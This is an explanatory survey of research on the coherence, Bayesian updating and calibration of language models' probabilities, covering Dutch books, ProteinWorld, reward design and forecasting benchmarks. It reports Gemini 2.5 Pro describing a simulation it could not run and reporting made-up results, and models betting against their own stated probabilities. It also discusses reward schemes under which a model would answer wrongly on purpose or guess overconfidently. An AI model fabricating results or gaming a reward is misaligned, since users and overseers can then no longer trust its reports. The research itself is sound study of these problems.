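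The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, called a stated probability. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) told models that they were expert predictors of future events and asked for the probability that the answer to a question was yes, as a single decimal between 0 and 1. The same question can get different answers because a language model usually picks each word at random. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable word, and at 1 it picks words according to its token probabilities.

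Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can ask it a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient is ill, and rescale the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to 1. If "yes" has a token probability of 0.45 and "no" has 0.15, rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25. This guarantees consistency only within that one question. If the researchers separately ask whether the patient is well, the rescaled probability of "yes" might be 0.40, although consistency with the first answer requires 0.25.

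Neither number is known to be the model's actual belief. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), therefore uses "belief" to mean the estimate that a prompt elicits, without assuming that this estimate matches any internal state.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

In Filbry and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen 2.5 32B gave a probability of 0.6 that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In a separate chat, it gave 0.5 that a non-Democrat would win. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.1.

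Suppose one contract pays $1 if a Democrat wins and another pays $1 if anyone else does. Someone who assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay $0.60 for the first contract and $0.50 for the second. Buying both costs $1.10 and returns exactly $1, whoever wins. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, they would instead lose money by selling both contracts for a total of $0.90 and then paying out $1.

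Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. One exists exactly when the probabilities break the rules, so researchers can look for broken rules with arithmetic instead of staging bets.

The rule for conjunctions works the same way. If someone gives 0.3 to "ill with a fever" and 0.2 to "fever", they would buy a contract on the first for $0.30 and sell one on the second for $0.20, at a net cost of $0.10. Whenever the first contract pays them $1, they owe $1 on the second, so they can never win the money back.

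To test Bayes' rule, the researcher asks the model for four probabilities: the prior, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the evidence if it is false, and the posterior. For example, a model that gives the earlier figures for illness and fever must give about 47% for illness given a fever to satisfy the rule.

### Errors like those people make

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair they asked for the probability of A, of B, of both, of either, and of each without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including these two:

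P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The models' errors followed a pattern psychologists had already found in people. Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms stayed near zero on average. Sums with more positive than negative terms came out too high. The larger model in each family made smaller errors, but no model was fully coherent.

One theory of human judgment explains the pattern by supposing that people imagine a few cases, count how many fit, and pull the result towards 0.5. For example, someone might imagine 10 cases and add one "yes" and one "no", which turns a probability p into (10p + 1)/12 on average. In the joint table for the illness, 17% of patients have a fever, 9.7% have chills without a fever, and 26.7% have at least one of the two. Judgments of these probabilities would average 0.225, 0.164 and 0.306, so the second sum would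 be 0.225 + 0.164 − 0.306 = 0.083 instead of zero. Every judgment includes an extra 1/12, and these extras cancel only if the sum has as many positive terms as negative ones.

Replacing a probability p with (10p + 1)/12 applies the exact Bayesian rule for a coin with a uniform prior to each proposition separately. The results are incoherent because the priors conflict. A uniform prior has an average of 0.5, but if two mutually exclusive events each have a prior average of 0.5, the average for "one or the other" must be 1, not 0.5. The simplest test of coherence is whether the probabilities for A and not A sum to 1. A model with this distortion can pass this test and still be incoherent, since (10p + 1)/12 and (10(1 − p) + 1)/12 always sum to 1.

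Zhu and Griffiths prefer this theory to one in which random noise corrupts each judgment, but they acknowledge that their results fit both. They also suggest that the pattern is inherent in autoregressive models, although they tested no other kind.

### Success, failure and growing evidence

More recent models still break the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models from eight companies 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked separately for the probability that the student would pass and the probability that the student would not. For one such pair, GPT-5.4 gave 72% and 20%, which add up to 92%.

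Averaged over all the scenarios, the totals from 14 models were 4.2 to 16.6 points too high, while those from Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 5.1 and 7.7 points too low. The error disappeared when the scenario stated the relevant rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, so that the models could repeat a probability instead of judging one themselves.

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic when its probabilities for success and failure have a high total, and pessimistic when the total is low. The labels don't fit the measure, which is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100 and stays the same if success and failure are swapped. In a smaller run, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave success an average probability of 49.8% and failure 56.4%, so it counts as optimistic even though it gave failure the higher probability. A high total shows only that the model gives too much probability to at least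 one of the outcomes.

Training after the text-prediction stage seems to affect the error. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after that training. The total fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. The log-loss theorem doesn't cover this training, so it gives no reason to expect the totals to stay near 100.

Five of the models also took two further tests in English:

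| Model | Conjunction errors | Reversals as evidence grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |

A model makes a conjunction error when it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A or B alone. In the other test, which Cho and Koshiyama call dose-response, the evidence for an outcome grows over four steps, and a reversal occurs when the probability moves the wrong way from one step to the next. Three of the models were given both tests in ten languages. Their conjunction error rates were at most 15%, while their reversal rates ranged from 26% to 47%.

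Cho and Koshiyama suggest that later training corrects violations of one-step rules more easily than inconsistency over a series of judgments. But violating the conjunction rule is always an error, because the rule holds for every joint distribution, whereas a reversal is an error only if the added evidence favours the outcome. A fourth hour of revision, for example, need not raise a student's chance of passing. Models that differ widely in the 60 scenarios also have very similar reversal rates, and some of the steps may be weaker evidence than the researchers intended.

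### Separate chats and a single chat

Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on questions about future events. They had ten scenarios for each of three rules. These answers came from Gemini in separate chats:

| Rule | One question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
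| A narrower event is no more probable | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |
| Rewording makes no difference | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

For almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the researchers put the related questions in one chat, with the earlier answers still visible, violations fell sharply for all three models. Gemini then broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of the 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules, but that nothing connects their answers from one chat to the next.

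The rates for separate chats overstate the problem in some ways. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation and used a sampling temperature of 0.7, at which the same question may get different answers. The test for narrower events used six thresholds per scenario, and one wrong pair among the 15 counted as a violation. Some questions were also not exactly equivalent. For example, courts can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, and Elon Musk could resign as head of Tesla without being removed. With ten scenarios per probability rule, each of these cases shifts a rate by ten points. Still, noise and loose wording are unlikely to explain gaps as large as 35% and 88%.

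Coherence within one chat is also easy to achieve, because the model can subtract its previous answer from 100%. If Gemini first gave a 35% chance of a blockade of Taiwan, it could subtract to get 65% for no blockade. If the researcher reversed the questions, Gemini might start with 88% for no blockade and then give 12% for a blockade. Each chat would be coherent, but the two probabilities of a blockade would differ by 23 percentage points.

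### Updates that are too small

These tests cover probabilities at a single moment. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested how probabilities change with evidence, using the token probabilities of whole phrases. In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is a statement that the speaker prefers reading social observers. Bayes' rule requires two quantities to be equal:

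expected update = ln[P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

observed update = ln(odds of Austen after the evidence) − ln(odds of Austen before it)

They calculated both for 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and opening text. The correlation between the two is their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906.

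A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope. If the expected updates are 1, 2 and 3 and the observed ones are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, the correlation is 1, though every update is 60% too small. Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1, but the slopes for the models that Imran and colleagues list were between 0.30 and 0.48, with Llama 3.1 8B at 0.457. If the doctor's updates had Llama's slope, a symptom with a likelihood ratio of 8 would multiply the odds by only 2.6. The doctor would then give a patient with both fever and chills a 43% chance of being ill instead of 88%.

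The slope is low partly because the updates were too small and partly because they were scattered. The usual least-squares slope equals the correlation between observed and expected updates, times the spread of the observed updates divided by the spread of the expected ones. For Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was 0.739, which, given the slope, means the observed updates were about 62% as spread out as they should have been. The scatter was considerable even in the largest models, where about a quarter of the updates went in the wrong direction.

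The expected updates may be unreliable because they depend on the probability of one particular wording of the evidence, which can differ from the probability of what it means. Imran and colleagues found that models' updates fell further short of the expected ones when the wording was less probable. They tested only base models, which have no training beyond text prediction, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. They also report that an earlier test by other researchers, which measured the size of the errors instead of a correlation, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

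In BayesBench, which included the coin-flip test, Samanta and colleagues found that larger models were better at inferring the hidden cause of the evidence and at combining evidence over several messages, but did not reliably make better predictions from what they had inferred.

Updates that depart from Bayes' rule can be better than ones that follow it. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates were from exact Bayesian ones under several ways of presenting evidence and asking for probabilities. With some methods the updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rule-of-thumb updates often led to better results on tasks that used the probabilities. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, so that applying Bayes'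 rule to them exactly gives wrong answers.

The earlier example, in which chills add no information beyond fever, shows how this can happen. A model that treats the two symptoms as independent and applies Bayes' rule exactly gets 88% instead of 47%. Moving the log odds only half as far as its likelihoods require would be incoherent with the model's own probabilities, but it would multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by √64 = 8 and give the correct answer, 8/17.

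*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) reports that models updated so poorly that their probabilities were often worse after they saw additional information.

### What reasoning and code change

Many recent language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Filbry and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning with ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds in which a model must identify which of eight proteins it has been given. The prompt includes the prior, the exact distribution of each protein's attributes and the results of the experiments so far. Because the proteins are fictional, the model can't have learned the answers from its training text.

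In a small example with four proteins, all equally likely beforehand, one measurement was −1.47. Two of the proteins hardly ever give such a value. For the other two, the likelihood ratio is about 29, so their exact probabilities are 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, which ranked the proteins correctly but gave the evidence too little weight. With reasoning, it wrote out the formula for a bell curve, evaluated it for each protein, applied Bayes' rule and got 0.967 and 0.033.

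The full experiment had 40 runs, one for each of eight proteins in five worlds, with up to six measurements per run. It covered five open models of roughly 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without reasoning, all five departed far from the exact posterior after a few measurements. When the models used their own probabilities to choose the next experiment, they ended up giving the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Three of the models could also run with reasoning, and their posteriors were then nearly exact however many measurements they had. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off at the length limit. The models often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of words.

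Filbry and colleagues also made a harder version, in which attributes depend on each other and experiments give noisy results. To find the likelihood of a result, one has to average over all possible values of the hidden attributes, and no formula gives this average. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of attributes for each protein and averages the likelihoods. In an example with two measurements, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the following probabilities:

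| Protein | Reference simulation | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini recognized that simulation was the right method, but it described a simulation it could not run and reported made-up results. When told not to simulate, it replaced some of the uncertain attributes with their averages and ruled out two proteins that had a combined probability of 42%. No later evidence could correct this mistake, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. Across all the runs with code, its probabilities were close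 to the reference and it identified proteins as well as the exact Bayesian did.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, had access to code, so the result for hard posteriors is based on one model and 40 runs. Not every model invented a simulation. Gemma identified that it couldn't run one and approximated the answer by hand.

ProteinWorld supplies every number that Bayes' rule needs, so a model that succeeds has shown that it can carry out the calculation. This does not test whether the model correctly updates its own probabilities, such as the probability of a blockade of Taiwan, in response to news.

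Filbry and colleagues' other task, a game of 20 questions about 40 animals, comes closer to this. They compared each model's probabilities for the candidate animals with those implied by its own judgments about single answers, such as whether a penguin swims. Without reasoning, the models were again badly inconsistent. Reasoning helped all three models that could use it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

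The comparison in this game is less controlled than in ProteinWorld, because Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated probabilities for models with it. Some of the improvement may come from this difference in measurement.

They also compared these models with BED-LLM, a system that takes only single likelihoods from a language model and does the rest of the updating in an outside program. With reasoning, the models identified the animals about as well without the program. This suggests that the models no longer need the program to play the game well, but a model can find the right animal without having exact probabilities along the way.

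### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Reasoning adds computation when a model answers, but further training can change the model beforehand. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a Bayesian program on tasks where evidence arrives in stages. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the method as supervised fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired answers.

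A network that learns from individual outcomes has to infer the posterior predictive probability from many cases, but a Bayesian program can supply that probability directly, as with the 0.76 after three fevers.

Learning to imitate these answers would not by itself make a model's probabilities for unrelated propositions coherent.

### Internal beliefs, stated beliefs and bets

Language models may hold better information than their answers show. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They fitted linear maps from the models' activations to the hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and tested the maps on new games. In four of five comparisons, the maps were more accurate than the models' answers to questions about the same facts. The exception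 was a word-guessing game, where the researchers had to use a different decoding method.

The comparison favours the maps, because the researchers fitted them to the true answers and the models had no such help. But when Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of map directly to the information in the prompt, it came close only in estimating how often an opponent chose each action. The activations therefore contain conclusions that the models had already partly worked out. These internal estimates were not reliably Bayesian either, and they departed further from Bayes' rule as a game went on.

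The models also made poor use of this information. They would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games by acting optimally on the decoded beliefs, and changing the activations to encode a different belief had only a weak effect on their choices. Whether the decoded information counts as a belief therefore depends partly on how belief is defined.

Stated probabilities don't reliably predict a model's actions either. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* describes a test on questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should buy a contract priced at $0.50, but the models often bet against their stated probabilities. The sure-loss argument assumes that an agent would trade at the prices its probabilities imply, so a Dutch book against these models is evidence that their probabilities are incoherent,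 not that they would lose money in that way.

Coherence and sincerity are separate properties. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully report probabilities that break the rules of probability. For example, a doctor may give 0.6 to "ill" and 0.5 to "well", which add up to more than 1, and still act on each number when asked about it.

### Could a language model ever be ideally rational?

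The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in a 2024 manuscript, *LLMs can never be ideally rational*, that the problem is one of principle. According to Filbry and colleagues' summary, he argues that a system that samples its probabilities as text cannot be ideally rational.

Sampling can make a model's stated probabilities incoherent even when their averages are coherent. Suppose a model answers 60% or 70%, equally often, when asked how likely an event is to happen, and 30% or 40%, equally often, when asked how likely it is not to happen. The averages, 65% and 35%, sum to 100%, but answers from two separate chats will do so only half the time. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from all its tokens has some chance of contradicting itself, however well it is trained.

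One reply is that sampling is optional, since at a temperature of 0 a model gives each prompt a single answer. An autoregressive model can assign any probability to a continuation of each prompt, so nothing in its form prevents those answers from being coherent. The argument that models can never be coherent therefore fails if it rests on sampling alone. This reply doesn't show that any existing model is coherent, and Zhu and Griffiths, who ran their models at temperatures of both 0 and 1, found errors in all of them.

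Another reply is that the standard is too high for any reasoner with limited time. Cooper's result on belief networks makes it very unlikely that any efficient method can compute exact posteriors for every set of connected propositions. If ideal rationality requires this, people and ordinary computer programs also fall short, so the argument does not distinguish language models from them.

A defender of language models can also point to programs outside the model. Filbry and colleagues recommend storing an explicit set of probabilities that carries over from one conversation to the next. If a program kept a single joint distribution and calculated every answer from it, the answers would be coherent, even if the model that wrote the program still sampled its words. The model would still have to supply the numbers in that distribution, and if its estimate of the chance of a blockade were bad,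 the program's answers would be coherent but based on that bad estimate.

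## Whether the probabilities match what happens: calibration of trained networks

A coherent set of probabilities can still be far from the truth. When the exact posterior is unknown, checking their accuracy means comparing them with outcomes. For networks, the usual comparison is a test of calibration.

### Measuring calibration

Few forecasts have exactly the same probability, so researchers group similar ones together. Suppose a network has made 100 forecasts:

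| Average forecast | Forecasts | Came true | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07

The ECE depends on how the forecasts are grouped. With all 100 forecasts in one group, the average forecast is 0.46 and the frequency is 0.43, so the ECE is only 0.03. The forecasts of 0.10 were too low, which partly offsets the forecasts that were too high.

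Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made these 100 forecasts would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average by chance, because the outcomes in a group of 20 or 40 rarely match the probability exactly. An ECE of 0.07 from so few cases is therefore little evidence of miscalibration.

When a question has several possible answers, researchers usually test only the probability of the network's top answer, which they call its confidence.

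### Calibrated but uninformative

In the illness example, the network that always answers 0.1 is calibrated and the doctor who starts from a prior of 0.5 is not. A network that looks only at fever, and gives 0.47 to patients who have one and 0.02 to those who don't, is calibrated too. Log loss gives a different ranking from ECE:

| Predictor | ECE | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0 | 0.325 |
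| Both symptoms, prior of 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.266 |
| Fever alone | 0 | 0.212 |
| Both symptoms, prior of 0.1 | 0 | 0.139 |

The doctor has a lower loss than the network that always outputs 0.1, because her probabilities at least distinguish between patients. Miscalibration accounts for 0.127 of her loss of 0.266, and she could remove that part by replacing each of her probabilities with the frequency of illness among the patients who received it. The remaining 0.139 is the uncertainty left once we know both symptoms. The same replacement can't help the fever-only network, which would have to take chills into account to improve.

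A stricter test checks calibration separately for each combination of symptoms. A constant prediction of 0.1 fails because 88% of patients with both symptoms are ill, and only the exact conditional probabilities pass. This test is impossible for photographs or English prose because almost every input occurs only once.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model trained only on a loss based on ECE. Its ECE fell almost to zero, but its accuracy was 25%, no better than random guessing.

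### Image classifiers and multiple-choice questions

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that image classifiers had become more accurate but also overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the ECE was 0.05 for a five-layer network of a 1990s design and 0.17 for a 110-layer network.

One possible reason is that the large network's outputs drifted towards 0 and 1. The training curves fit this explanation, since late in training the network's log loss on new images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Wu and colleagues later analysed this kind of drift in a single sigmoid unit.

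Guo and colleagues found a simple correction, temperature scaling. It divides every raw score by one number T, chosen to give the lowest log loss on examples kept out of training. With T = 2, for example, a raw score of 1.96 becomes 0.98, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

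Large language models were better calibrated at first. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave base models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability assigned to each option's letter. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration generally improved with size. But calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because the model gave that option too little probability.

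Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences and found them badly miscalibrated, though a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also shows that, on part of MMLU, GPT-4 was highly calibrated before post-training and significantly less so afterwards.

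Scaling by a single temperature isn't always enough to calibrate a network. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had a calibration error of 0.195 after preference training. Temperature scaling lowered the error only to 0.113, while further training designed to restore calibration lowered it to 0.024.

### When next-word training calibrates whole answers

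In a multiple-choice test, one token stands for the whole answer. An open question such as "What is the capital of France?" has many correct wordings, so no single token's probability is the model's confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* therefore measures confidence by sampling. The model answers each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, the answers are grouped by meaning, and the share of the largest group is the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, then across all the questions where the largest group has a 70% share, that group is right about 70% of the time.

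They ran more than 650 such tests on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer.

Their explanation builds on the earlier result that a network is calibrated if no relabelling of its outputs would lower its log loss. To lower the probability of its most likely answer from 70% to 60%, a language model has to make every wording of that answer less probable. Because it generates one token at a time, it has to start this adjustment at the first token, which it can do only if it can already estimate how likely it is to give that answer. The researchers have only partial proofs that training finds easily learned adjustments that lower the loss.

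The explanation predicts that reasoning will worsen calibration, because on a hard problem a model can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Base models that wrote out their steps were indeed poorly calibrated on maths, and tended to be underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify.

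To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers also trained a small add-on for Qwen 2.5 base models to predict, from a maths question alone, how the model's own final answers would be distributed. This task doesn't require the right answer to the question. Calibration was better where the add-on's predictions were accurate.

The explanation applies only to training on log loss or another proper loss, and a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B is consistent with this limit. The base version and a version trained further on example answers, also on log loss, were both fairly well calibrated. The third version, trained to favour the answers that people or other models prefer, was significantly miscalibrated.

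### Why a reward for right answers leads to overconfidence

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. For maths and code, the score is often simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers, and the evidence it can use makes one of them right 60% of the time. If it gives the likelier answer with probability q, its expected reward is

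0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This expected reward is highest at q = 1, whereas log loss would be lowest at q = 0.6. The reward is 1 minus the absolute error, which, as shown earlier, is not a proper loss. The trained model would give the same answer every time if asked the same question 50 times, so its sampled confidence would be 100% on questions it gets right 60% of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that maximising this reward always puts all the probability on a single correct response. This claim is too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. A model that answered every question correctly and with certainty would also be perfectly calibrated. Miscalibration arises when the model remains certain on new questions that it sometimes gets wrong.

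They observed this when they trained Qwen3 8B with such a reward. On problems from a 2024 maths competition, its average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. So most of the overconfidence was there before this training, and the training made it moderately worse.

Ordinary tests create a similar incentive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing is always the better strategy.

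But losing calibration can have a benefit. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should sometimes produce false statements even under ideal conditions, and that post-training reduces them but makes the model somewhat less calibrated. A model that samples "Paris" 70% of the time and "Lyon" 30% of the time may be calibrated, but most users would prefer that it always answer "Paris".

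### Scoring the stated probability

One way to keep the better answers and still have a usable probability is to have the model state its confidence separately. Without special training, these stated confidences are often poorly calibrated. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for GPT-5-nano on a task about humour. Adjusting the confidences with a fitted sigmoid lowered the errors to 0.03 and 0.01.

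The relabelled confidences were still not very informative. After relabelling, both models had a Brier score (the average squared error) of about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. On another task, GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.62 and a Brier score of 0.53. A model that stated 78% every time and was right 15% of the time would have nearly the same figures.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state better confidences by making the Brier score part of the reward. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q, and receives

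reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, because squared error is proper. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss is also proper, but it would not work here. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get a reward of zero, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would therefore get more reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this because an answer with an accurately stated chance p of being right gets an average reward of p², which is never negative.

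They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
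| The same, with a second network to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.53, whereas base models' sampled answers are well calibrated. A stated confidence is text, so training on log loss matches it to what people write rather than to how often the model is right.

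Rewarding only correct answers lowered the ECE on the training task from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model answered more questions correctly. A model that always gave 100% confidence and was wrong on 37% of questions would have exactly these scores. Adding a Brier score term to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The confidences were still only moderately informative, since the model's Brier score was 0.21 and a constant confidence of 62% would have given 0.236.

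On the other question sets, the ECE was still 0.21, so calibration carried over only partly. Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in 2022 when they trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were well calibrated on trivia, the training task, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether the combined reward harms accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that it did on maths problems, and proved that in an overconfident model, the training step that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. Damani and colleagues proved that a model can earn the highest reward without giving up accuracy. Both can be right, because the first proof is about individual training steps and the second is about a model that has already reached the highest reward.

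Ma and colleagues' method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, applying each reward only to its own part of the text. For Qwen3 8B, it lowered the average ECE over five maths tests from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy as high as under the ordinary reward. Both groups trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these effects may differ in size in the strongest models of 2026.

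Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. A model that nearly always outputs 95% will seldom be rewarded for 40%, even when 40% would score better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first training the model on examples with a wide range of confidences, based on how often its own sampled answers were right. This improved calibration across 16 tests. In the coding experiments of *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), however, models trained with two of the calibration rewards, including Damani and colleagues', still gave only a few different confidence values, and gave the same ones for right and wrong answers.

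### Forecasts of real events

A maths problem already has a fixed answer, and a model may have seen the answer to a trivia question in training. Forecasts of future events avoid both problems, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) shortens the wait by asking for forecasts as of a past date, after the models' training data ends, on events whose outcomes are now known. It reports both ECE and the Brier score, because a forecaster that separates the events that happen from those that don't can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident.

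The Brier score also depends on the questions. If only 10% of the events in a set happen, always answering 10% gives a score of 0.09. A comparison is therefore informative only when all the forecasters answer the same questions. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) makes such a comparison on 4,974 questions:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single language model | 0.095 |
| Combination of language models | 0.087 |
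| Recalibrated outside forecast | 0.076 |
| Outside forecast combined with language models | 0.073 |

The language models did worse than the outside forecast, but adding their forecasts to it improved it by about 3%, so they contained some information that it lacked. The scores don't show how much of the models' disadvantage came from poor calibration and how much from having less information. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that a forecaster with better calibration (a lower ECE) isn't necessarily more accurate (a lower Brier score).

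Outcomes can also show whether a model changes its probabilities by the right amount. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) proposes a test for models that read evidence about a scientific hypothesis in stages. The test compares cases where a model started from similar odds. If the model multiplied the odds by 8 in one group of cases and hardly changed them in another, the odds that a hypothesis turns out to be supported should be 8 times as high in the first group. If they are only 4 times as high, the model overreacts, and shrinking its updates by a third on the log-odds scale would correct them on average.

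Imran and colleagues compared a model's updates with its own likelihoods. This test compares the updates with what turned out to be true, so a model with bad likelihoods could pass the first test and fail this one.
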